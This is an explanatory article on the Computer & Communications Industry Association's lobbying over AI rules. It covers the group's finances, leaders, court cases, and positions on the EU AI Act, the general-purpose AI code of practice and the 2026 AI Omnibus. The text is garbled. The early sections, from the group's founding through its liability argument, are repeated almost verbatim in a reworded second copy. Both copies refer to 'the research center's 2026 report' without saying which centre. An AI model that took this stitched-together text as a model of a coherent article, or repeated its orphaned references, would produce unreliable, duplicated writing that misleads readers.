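# How the leaders of the Computer &amp; Communications Industry Association lobby on AI rules

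## The association, its presidents and its Brussels heads

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association for technology companies, with its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It lobbies governments, goes to court and publishes economic research on behalf of its members, and this work now includes rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The Brussels office, CCIA Europe, deals with the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. The American staff cover Congress and the state legislatures.

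Seven chief executives of technology companies started the group in 1972. Much of its early work opposed the dominant companies of the time, and it often wanted the government to do more about them. According to CCIA, it won access to records in the Justice Department's case against IBM and wrote a paper on how IBM treated competitors in mainframe computers. It moved from California to Washington in 1975. It later worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in PC operating systems.

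CCIA's members now include some of the dominant companies, such as Amazon, Apple, Intel and Samsung, alongside Cloudflare, eBay, Mozilla, Red Hat and Uber. Fortune (2022) described CCIA as the group that represents the major tech companies. CCIA says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people and invest over $100 billion in research and development. Their interests in AI differ. Amazon trains large models and rents out the computers that run them, while a company like Uber or eBay mostly cares about what it may do with AI inside its own service. CCIA therefore has reasons to fight rules on both building and using AI.

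### Money

As a tax-exempt group in the United States, CCIA files a yearly tax return. ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association* collects the figures from these returns. They show that the group has grown quickly and had one very unusual year.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions (part of revenue) | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.6 million | $5.4 million | $6.8 million |
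| 2020 | $6.7 million | $3.6 million | $5.9 million |
| 2021 | $13.2 million | $10.0 million | $12.6 million |
| 2022 | $84.1 million | $80.0 million | $83.2 million |
| 2023 | $18.9 million | $14.9 million | $18.1 million |

Pay for executives and other staff came to about $3.7 million in 2022, less than 5% of that year's expenses. Advertising is the most likely use of the rest. CCIA was then fighting the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms. The bill did not become law. NetChoice's *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill* put CCIA's share of the ad spending at more than $23 million, the most of any group. That leaves much of the jump unexplained, but it shows that the members can multiply the association's budget within a year when a bill worries them enough. For 2024, Impala's *Computer and Communications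 Industry Association* gives revenue of about $24 million, nearly three times the 2019 figure, with no comparable ad campaign to explain the increase.

LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* shows that CCIA declared four full-time lobbyists and lobbying costs of between €400,000 and €499,999 for 2018 in the EU's Transparency Register. Lobbyists report their own spending in the register, and these costs are only part of CCIA's whole budget. Some members spend much more in their own names. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by critics of corporate lobbying, lists Amazon at €9 million a year and Apple at €8 million. CCIA's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much money supports its positions in Brussels, because its members can also lobby for them separately.

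In the United States, CCIA's federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 18, 2026, lists "AI Preemption" and "AI Voluntary Commitments" among the subjects its lobbyists raised. Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The very long list also includes patents, satellite spectrum, children's online safety, Korean platform rules and the 2022 antitrust bill. Campaign donations play little part in this lobbying. CCIA's political action committee, which can give to candidates, took in about $10,400 in 2025 and paid out $12,000, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission.

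### Washington: Ed Black and Matt Schruers

Ed Black ran CCIA from 1995 until December 31, 2019. Before that, he worked for two members of Congress and several secretaries of state and commerce, and then practiced law. CCIA still uses his slogan, "open markets, open systems, and open networks". CCIA's retirement notice (2019) describes him as a believer in the industry who was also an early critic and warned that people of ill will could misuse its technology.

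The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year after Black stepped down, so his successors have run CCIA's AI campaigns. They inherited an organization that already knew how to run such campaigns. In 2000, CCIA published a study it had commissioned from Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors on the role of government in a digital economy. Stiglitz won the Nobel prize in economics soon afterward. In 2007, CCIA published its first estimate of what copyright exceptions are worth to the American economy. It opened its Brussels office in 2009. In 2012, it joined the internet blackout against two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, which Congress then dropped. Black stayed on as an adviser and board member, and the 2023 tax return still lists him as unpaid chairman.

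Matt Schruers took over as president. A lawyer, he joined CCIA from the firm Morrison & Foerster in 2005 and became vice president for law and policy in 2010 and chief operating officer in June 2019 (CCIA, 2019). In private practice he had specialized in intellectual property, antitrust and intermediary liability, the question of when a company is legally responsible for what other people do with its service. That last specialty is useful background for AI, where much of the argument is about whether a model's maker should be responsible for what its users do. He also taught internet law at Georgetown and American University for more than ten years.

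Schruers's public manner is drier than Black's. When supporters of the antitrust bill said in 2022 that they had the votes, he replied that in that case "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". Schruers, by then president and chief executive, welcomed Matt Mandel as the new head of federal affairs in a July 2026 statement from CCIA (2026). Two months earlier CCIA (2026) had put Brian McMillan, one of its federal lobbyists, in charge of developing US policy. It also put Burke Kappler, who had spent 19 years at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of its litigation center.

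### Brussels: from Waterworth to Friedlaender

James Waterworth led the Brussels office in the first half of the 2010s. In 2014, when the EU's top court gave people a right to have some search results about them removed, he warned that the ruling would allow large-scale private censorship.

Christian Borggreen followed him. He had spent four years at the US Mission to the EU, where he led the American government's advocacy on internet issues. CCIA hired him in the summer of 2014 to work on digital trade and internet governance (CCIA, 2014). He later became vice president and head of the office, according to *Christian Borggreen*, a profile by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel. His career broadly reflects the office's original purpose, which was to explain American internet companies to European officials and European officials to the companies.

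Daniel Friedlaender, a Swiss and Canadian national, began as a political staffer in Canada, represented the recording industry in Europe, and from 2016 opened and ran the Brussels office of the broadcaster Sky. Record labels and broadcasters have often opposed internet companies, above all on copyright. CCIA appointed him senior vice president and head of its Brussels office on September 20, 2023, when the EU institutions were in the last months of negotiating the AI Act (CCIA, 2023). In his first statement he said that Europeans had seen "a plethora of new EU digital and tech rules" and now needed to see benefits from them. He wanted to build coalitions with other industries and with civil society. He was still in the post in May 2026, when CCIA Europe named him as its responsible person in Ireland's lobbying register (Lobbying.ie, *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA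 Europe)*, 2026).

Most of the office's statements on AI come from a more junior employee, Boniface de Champris. He joined CCIA Europe as a policy manager in 2023 and worked on the AI Act and its accompanying codes of practice. In February 2026 the office promoted him to AI Policy Lead (Advanced Television, *CCIA Brussels team makes hires and promotions*, 2026).

### How the group works

CCIA usually starts a campaign by writing a position paper that sets out what its members want. In 2026, for example, it released one on the worst barriers to digital trade in the G20 countries just before their trade ministers met. After publishing a paper, its staff try to make the same points to policymakers. In 2026, they testified before a Maryland Senate committee against HB 952, a bill on AI chatbots.

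Private meetings are harder to see, but Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)*, an entry in Ireland's lobbying register, records one with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament. It covered the AI Act, the deadlines for companies and the "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act. CCIA Europe joined the register in May 2026, weeks before Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the EU Council and began chairing negotiations among the member states. CCIA Europe also hosts its own events, including a "European AI Roundtable" on December 11, 2025, about the AI Act's code of practice on transparency.

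CCIA often signs letters and court briefs with other groups. In *Bogard v. Alphabet*, a case about legal protection for internet companies, it filed a joint brief with NetChoice, another tech trade group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization that many people would not think of as an industry voice. If a state legislature passes a bill, opponents can still write to the governor and ask for a veto. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models, in September 2024.

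The research center's 2026 report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) drew on eight surveys of more than 18,000 Americans. It found that 75% of adults had used such tools, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% used them every day. These figures are good evidence that the products are popular, but much weaker evidence of what people think about regulation, because people can use a product daily and still want rules for it.

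CCIA and NetChoice also challenged in court two state laws on how social media companies moderate content. Florida's SB 7072 restricted large platforms' power to suspend political candidates, and Texas's HB 20 barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The associations argued that choosing what to publish is speech protected by the First Amendment. On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the First Amendment question. The ruling kept the laws on hold without settling whether they were constitutional.

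Recent suits over children's access have gone worse. In October 2024 the two groups sued over Florida's HB 3, which bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked the account limits in June 2025, but an appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while the case continues. In October 2025 CCIA sued over Texas's SB 2420, which requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent for each download by a minor. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it that December, comparing it to a law requiring bookstores to check every customer's age. An appeals court then allowed enforcement, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. CCIA has the staff and money to sue, so its threats to do so are credible, but a legislator who has followed these cases would not assume that it will win.

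### What it wants on AI, and what counts as a frontier model

CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page with its general position, calls for flexible frameworks instead of "overly detailed rules". It also warns that a state that regulates broadly while others do not will put itself at a competitive disadvantage. The most specific part is about liability. CCIA wants laws to ensure that developers (who build an AI system) and deployers (who put it to use) are not held liable for users' harmful actions. Users should not be held liable for flaws that someone deliberately built into a model. CCIA's reason is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

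I expect few people would object to that reason, but it does not always support CCIA's conclusion. Suppose a user asks a model for help with a cyberattack. The user is to blame, but the developer may be the only party who could have prevented it, by training the model to refuse or by testing it before release. Under CCIA's own principle, the developer would then bear some of the responsibility.

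## The association, its presidents and its Brussels heads

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association for technology companies. Its main office is in Washington, and it has others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It lobbies governments, goes to court and publishes economic research on behalf of its members. Its work now covers rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The Brussels office, CCIA Europe, deals with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. The American staff cover Congress and the state legislatures.

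Seven chief executives of technology companies started CCIA in 1972. Much of its early work opposed the dominant companies of the day, and it often wanted the government to do more about them. By its own account, it gained access to records in the Justice Department's case against IBM and wrote a paper on IBM's anticompetitive conduct in mainframe computers. It moved from California to Washington in 1975. It later worked with regulators before a judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers.

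CCIA's members now include dominant companies such as Amazon, Apple, Intel and Samsung, alongside Cloudflare, eBay, Mozilla, Red Hat and Uber. Fortune (2022) described it as the group that represents the major tech companies. CCIA says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people and invest over $100 billion in research and development. Their interests in AI differ because Amazon trains large models and rents out the computers that run them, while companies like Uber and eBay have more at stake in how they may use AI in their own services. CCIA therefore has reasons to fight rules on both building and using AI.

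### Money

ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association* collects figures from the yearly tax returns that CCIA files in the United States as a tax-exempt group. The figures show that CCIA has grown quickly, with one very strange year.

| Year | Revenue | Contributions (part of revenue) | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.6 million | $5.4 million | $6.8 million |
| 2020 | $6.7 million | $3.6 million | $5.9 million |
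| 2021 | $13.2 million | $10.0 million | $12.6 million |
| 2022 | $84.1 million | $80.0 million | $83.2 million |
| 2023 | $18.9 million | $14.9 million | $18.1 million |

Pay for executives and other staff came to about $3.7 million in 2022, less than 5% of CCIA's expenses that year. Most of the rest most likely went on advertising. CCIA was then fighting the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms. NetChoice's *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill* put CCIA's share of the ad spending at more than $23 million, the most of any group. That still doesn't explain a good deal of the jump. But the association's budget can evidently multiply within a year, and it did so while CCIA was opposing a bill that Schruers, its president, called one of the most radical proposals to regulate a leading industry. The bill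 did not become law. For 2024, Impala's *Computer and Communications Industry Association* gives revenue of about $24 million, nearly three times the 2019 figure.

CCIA declared between €400,000 and €499,999 in EU lobbying costs for 2018, with four full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*. The figure comes from the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists report their own spending, and covers only lobbying, not CCIA's whole budget. Some members now spend far more in their own names. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by critics of corporate lobbying, lists Amazon at €9 million a year and Apple at €8 million. Because these companies can lobby separately for the same positions, CCIA's own budget is a poor guide to the total spent promoting a position it takes in Brussels.

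In the United States, CCIA's federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 18, lists "AI Preemption" and "AI Voluntary Commitments" among its lobbying subjects. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The very long list also includes patents, satellite spectrum, children's online safety and Korean platform rules, and it still includes the antitrust bill from 2022. The association itself gives little to candidates. Its political action committee, the fund for such donations, took in about $10,400 in 2025 and paid out $12,000, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission.

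### Washington: Ed Black and Matt Schruers

Ed Black ran CCIA from 1995 until December 31, 2019. Before that he worked for two members of Congress and several secretaries of state and commerce, and then practiced law. He championed "open markets, open systems, and open networks", a slogan CCIA still uses. The retirement notice from CCIA (2019) describes him as a believer in the industry and an early critic who warned that people of ill will could misuse its technology.

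Black left more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so his successors ran the campaigns over it. He left them an organization already experienced in campaigning. In 2000, CCIA published a study of the role of government in a digital age, which it had commissioned from Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors. Stiglitz won the Nobel prize in economics soon afterward. In 2007, CCIA published its first estimate of what copyright exceptions are worth to the American economy, and in 2009 it opened its Brussels office. In 2012, it joined the internet blackout against two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, which Congress then dropped. Black stayed on as an adviser and board member, and the 2023 tax return still lists him as chairman, without pay.

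Matt Schruers took over as president. A lawyer, he joined CCIA in 2005 from Morrison & Foerster, became vice president for law and policy in 2010, and was promoted to chief operating officer in June 2019 (CCIA, 2019). In private practice he had specialized in intellectual property, antitrust and intermediary liability, which concerns when a company is legally responsible for what other people do with its service. That last specialty is useful background for AI, where much of the argument is about whether a model's maker should be responsible for what its users do. He also taught internet law and intellectual property at Georgetown and American University for more than ten years.

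In 2022, with the antitrust bill still waiting for a vote, Schruers said bluntly that if its supporters had enough votes "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". He was still president and chief executive in July 2026, when CCIA (2026) quoted him welcoming Matt Mandel as the new head of federal affairs. Two months earlier, the association had put Brian McMillan, one of its federal lobbyists, in charge of developing US policy, and Burke Kappler, who had spent 19 years at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of its litigation center (CCIA, 2026).

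### Brussels: from Waterworth to Friedlaender

James Waterworth led the Brussels office before AI was much of an issue there. In 2014, when the EU's top court gave people a right to have some search results about them removed, he warned that the ruling opened the door to large-scale private censorship.

Christian Borggreen came next. He had spent four years at the US Mission to the EU, where he led the American government's advocacy on internet issues, before CCIA hired him to work on digital trade and internet governance (CCIA, 2014). He later became vice president and head of the office, the titles listed in *Christian Borggreen*, a profile by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel.

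Daniel Friedlaender, a Swiss and Canadian national, began as a political staffer in Canada, represented the recording industry in Europe, and in 2016 opened the Brussels office of the broadcaster Sky, which he then ran. Record labels and broadcasters have often opposed internet companies, above all on copyright. CCIA (2023) announced his appointment as senior vice president and head of office on September 20, 2023, when the EU institutions were in the last months of negotiating the AI Act. In his first statement he said that Europeans had seen "a plethora of new EU digital and tech rules" and now needed to see benefits from them. He wanted to build coalitions with other industries and with civil society. Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* (2026) shows that he was still in charge in May 2026, when CCIA Europe named him as its responsible person in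 Ireland's lobbying register.

Most of the office's statements on AI come from a more junior employee, Boniface de Champris. He joined CCIA Europe as a policy manager in 2023 and worked on the AI Act and its accompanying codes of practice. The office promoted him to AI Policy Lead in February 2026, according to Advanced Television's *CCIA Brussels team makes hires and promotions* (2026).

### How the group works

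CCIA does much of its lobbying through position papers that set out what its members want. In 2026 it released one on the main barriers to digital trade in the G20 countries, just before their trade ministers met. Its staff also lobby legislators in person. That same year, they testified before a Maryland Senate committee against HB 952, a bill on AI chatbots.

Private meetings are harder to see, but some appear in Ireland's lobbying register. Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* records a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, about the AI Act, the deadlines for companies and the "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act. CCIA Europe joined the register in May 2026, weeks before Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the EU Council, whose holder chairs negotiations among the member states. The office also hosts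 events, including one of CCIA's European AI Roundtables on December 11, 2025, which covered the AI Act's code of practice on transparency.

CCIA signs letters and court briefs with other groups, including some that many people would not associate with industry. In *Bogard v. Alphabet*, a case about legal protection for internet companies, it filed a joint brief with NetChoice, another tech trade group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. If a state legislature passes a bill, opponents can still write to the governor and ask for a veto. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models, in September 2024.

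The research center's 2026 report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) drew on eight surveys of more than 18,000 Americans. Three in four adults had used such tools, up from 45% two years earlier, and 30% used them every day. These surveys are good evidence that the products are popular, but much weaker evidence of what people think about regulation, because people can use a product daily and still want rules for it.

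CCIA and NetChoice also challenged two state laws in court over how social media companies moderate content. Florida's SB 7072 restricted large platforms' power to suspend political candidates, and Texas's HB 20 barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Both cases reached the Supreme Court, which sent them back on July 1, 2024 because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The laws stayed on hold, but the Court did not decide whether they were constitutional.

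The suits over children's access have gone worse lately. In October 2024 the two groups sued over Florida's HB 3, which bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked the account limits in June 2025, but an appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while the case continues. In October 2025 CCIA sued over Texas's SB 2420, which requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent for each download by a minor. Judge Robert Pitman blocked it that December, comparing it to a law that made bookstores check the age of every customer. An appeals court then allowed enforcement, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. CCIA's threats to sue are therefore credible, but a legislator who has followed these cases would not assume it will win.

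### What it wants on AI, and what counts as a frontier model

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the page with its general position, CCIA asks for adaptable frameworks instead of "overly detailed rules". It also warns that a state may put itself at a competitive disadvantage if it regulates too broadly while others do not. The most specific part is about liability. CCIA wants laws to ensure that neither developers (who build an AI system) nor deployers (who put it to use) are liable for the harmful actions of users. It also says users should not be liable for flaws deliberately built into a model. It argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

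Few people would object to that reason, but it does not always support CCIA's conclusion. If a user asks a model for help with a cyberattack, the user is to blame, but the developer may be best able to stop it, by training the model to refuse or by testing it before release. By CCIA's own principle, the developer would then bear some of the responsibility.

This matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A legislator who wants to put duties only on those models needs a way to identify them. Capability is hard to use as the test because nobody can measure it before the model exists, and experts disagree about how to measure it afterward. Many laws therefore use training computation, the number of basic arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. A developer can estimate this in advance, usually by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable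 numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text), and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26, which is a common threshold. Only a company with a great deal of money can train at that scale, so the threshold exempts small developers. But training methods keep improving, so a newer model below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it.

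## The EU AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behavior. High-risk systems come next. These either serve a sensitive purpose on the Act's list, such as hiring or border control, or act as a safety part in a regulated product such as a medical device. Their makers must manage the risks, keep records and complete a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that the system meets the rules. For some other systems, the Act only requires transparency. Chatbot makers, for example, must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated images need a mark that software can detect. Most AI falls into none of these groups and faces almost no requirements under the Act.

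General-purpose AI (GPAI) models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. The Act therefore sets separate duties for their providers. All providers must document their models, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

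### From the 2021 proposal to the 2023 deal

CCIA was much happier with the Act before it had rules for general-purpose models. In March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the law, Christian Borggreen, then head of the Brussels office, wrote to ask that duties apply only to a narrow set of high-risk uses. He warned that conformity assessments would delay new products and encourage European innovators to launch elsewhere (CCIA, 2021). The proposal included the assessments anyway, along with fines of up to 6% of global revenue. In a statement from CCIA (2021), Borggreen still called the proposal's risk-based approach encouraging and asked for clarifications to avoid red tape. A year later, CCIA asked the European Parliament for a narrower definition of AI and warned against blanket bans.

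After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models underneath such products. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training.

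CCIA Europe opposed nearly all of this in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), its paper for the final negotiations. It objected that the duties went far beyond those for high-risk systems, and that the term "general-purpose AI" could cover simple models that recognize straight lines. It argued that whoever deploys a model knows best how people will use it, so some of the duties should apply to ChatGPT rather than to the underlying GPT-3 model. It also wanted to exempt developers who, in good faith, prohibit high-risk uses in their instructions.

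The point about simple models was fair, and the Act now reserves its heavier duties for the most advanced ones. The ChatGPT example is weaker, because OpenAI both built the model and ran the chatbot. A company that builds on someone else's model can watch its customers, but it can't easily find out what the training data contained or remove a dangerous ability. The exemption would also have been easy to get. Because bad faith is hard to prove, a developer could have forbidden high-risk uses in its instructions and done little to stop them.

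In November 2023 CCIA and five other associations signed a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), which objected to classifying models as "highly capable" by criteria with no clear link to risk. The 10^25 threshold is open to this objection because it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do.

Negotiators reached a deal late on December 8, 2023. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), Daniel Friedlaender, the new head of the office, said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and warned of "potentially disastrous consequences" for the European economy. CCIA objected most to the "stringent obligations" on developers of models that many other products depend on. It welcomed one change, which lets a developer show that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk. When the member states approved the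 final wording in February 2024, Boniface de Champris, who handles AI policy for the office, said that many of the rules were still unclear (CCIA Europe, 2024).

Shortly before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large tech companies had largely prevented "much-needed requirements" for foundation models. Both sides exaggerated. The final Act puts duties on providers of these models, and the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce its risks, and the Act requires this only for the most advanced models. It also drops the duty to involve independent experts.

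### The code, draft by draft

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should carry out its GPAI duties, so it provides for a code of practice that does. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it obeys the Act.

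The experts published their first draft on November 14, 2024, and their second on December 19. CCIA Europe criticized the second draft the same day in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024). It complained that stakeholders had only had 10 days to review the first draft, and that nobody could tell how the experts had handled hundreds of responses within two weeks. It also objected to "far-reaching copyright measures" and said the text would put trade secrets at risk. De Champris warned that developers might not sign. CCIA's most serious charge was that the experts had revived mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers, both of which it said lawmakers had "already explicitly rejected."

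The third draft followed on March 11, 2025. Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that De Champris saw "limited progress". He still objected to the copyright and transparency duties, again because of trade secrets, and to "burdensome external risk assessments".

The final version came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the GPAI duties took effect. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), de Champris granted that the safety measures were clearer but called them "overly prescriptive", again giving external evaluations as his example. He thought the copyright chapter had become worse. It now included a complaints system, specific requirements for search engines and what he called vague processes for developing new ways to opt out of training. He no longer mentioned trade secrets. One likely reason is that the final code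 lets providers withhold the documentation meant for regulators until a regulator requests it and states a legal basis.

CCIA was right about the lack of time, and its opponents made the same complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* revealed that the European Writers' Council privately told the Commission the procedure was rushed. CCIA is partly right about copyright, because the Act requires a policy and a summary of training data but doesn't mention a complaints system. But a duty to "have a policy" is so vague that a code that only repeated it would be useless.

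### Did lawmakers reject outside assessment?

The negotiations give CCIA's claim some support. The Parliament proposed a duty to involve independent experts, CCIA called it "disproportionate and unworkable in practice", and the final Act left it out. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator. Commenting on the third draft, Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another industry group, also told Euronews that third-party risk assessment before and after release was not an obligation in the Act itself.

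However, lawmakers left outside testing optional rather than explicitly rejecting it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, mentions independent external testing alongside internal testing as a way to examine these models. The final code asks signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the provider can't find anyone suitable. CCIA could reasonably argue that this turns an option into an expectation, but the expectation applies only to companies that choose to sign.

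CCIA's claim about company size is harder to defend, because the Act provided from the start for treating smaller and larger developers somewhat differently. Under Article 56, reporting commitments in these codes should reflect differences in participants' size and capacity.

### Complaints that the code was too weak

Many others thought the experts had given the industry too much. In its statement *From bad to worse*, CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, called the third draft a "serious regression" from the second. News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, asked whether no code might be better. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that developers could still choose whether to deal with the most serious risks to fundamental rights.

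The changes between the drafts support these complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl found that under the second draft, developers were to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, while under the third they only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The third draft also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to a list of risks they might consider. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change in lobbying papers, in identical words.

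The two groups also described how the companies got their access. The Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organizations to take part but invited the model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. About half of the companies on the reported list were American, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Everyone else attended crowded online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves. They had to submit questions in advance, and the office usually took the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers.

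Corporate Europe Observatory opposes the industry and relied partly on anonymous sources, but the matching papers are strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated. CCIA was making similar arguments about the code's scope, though the papers do not show what CCIA itself achieved.

This access became more controversial near the end of the drafting. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading American companies. After the final version came out, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risks. They asked why most providers had reportedly received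 the full text of the final draft when nobody had consulted the Parliament.

CCIA does not seem to have gotten what it most wanted on safety, since outside evaluation stayed in every draft. The industry did better on copyright and discrimination, at least up to the third draft.

### Who signed

De Champris said that signatories would "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" unless the code improved. Still, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. CCIA member Amazon signed, as did IBM, which owns another member, Red Hat. Apple, also a member, is not on the list.

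Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which includes the outside evaluations that CCIA had opposed for months. xAI has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quoted Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", an argument CCIA also made.

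The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code seems unlikely to put them at a large disadvantage, since most of the leading developers signed it voluntarily. Some may have signed mainly because they feared closer scrutiny if they didn't, so their signatures don't prove that the code is easy to follow. CCIA had warned that developers might not sign, which may have been true of the second draft, before the experts softened it.

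### The call to stop the clock

On June 26, 2025, as EU leaders met in Brussels and the code was still unfinished, CCIA asked for a pause in applying the whole Act. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), Friedlaender said that Europe "cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake". CCIA wanted the leaders to tell the Commission to "stop the clock" until the missing guidance and technical standards were ready.

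CCIA offered two pieces of evidence for a pause. The first was the delay in standards, which was real. Standards turn general duties into specific steps that a company can follow, and without them a company may spend money on the wrong steps. The second was the Commission's projection that AI would add €3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030. That is an estimate of what AI might be worth rather than what the Act might cost, and CCIA did not estimate how much of it a pause would save.

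The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2, 2025. It published its guidelines only on July 18, so companies had about two weeks to read them. But the Act barred the Commission from fining providers for the first year, which made the short notice less serious. The case for a delay was stronger for high-risk systems, because the standards for them were still missing.

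### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules and trim some other duties. In January 2026, CCIA Europe submitted its requests in *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026). Negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, and it became law in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| What CCIA wanted | What the law says |
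|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk rules: December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products | Both dates, as requested |
| 12 more months to mark and label AI output, for new and existing systems | Four more months, for marking only, and only for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| Small-company relief for all firms | Relief for small firms and for "small mid-caps", the next size up |
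| No registration of systems deemed not high-risk | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
| Wider permission to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Permission for all AI systems, where strictly necessary |
| No enforceable duty on companies to teach staff about AI | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |

The dates were CCIA's biggest success. In 2025 it had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after guidance or standards became available. The Commission's proposal linked the dates to readiness, but it would have let the Commission bring the rules into force as little as six months after deciding preparations were complete. CCIA then asked for fixed dates instead. It can't take much of the credit, because the dates were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible ones, and the Parliament and member states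 both backed them by March. The law's stated reason for the delay, the missing standards, was also CCIA's.

The delay matters beyond the new start date because the high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market by then, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the rules. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) warned that a delay would let companies go on releasing risky systems without safeguards for more than a year.

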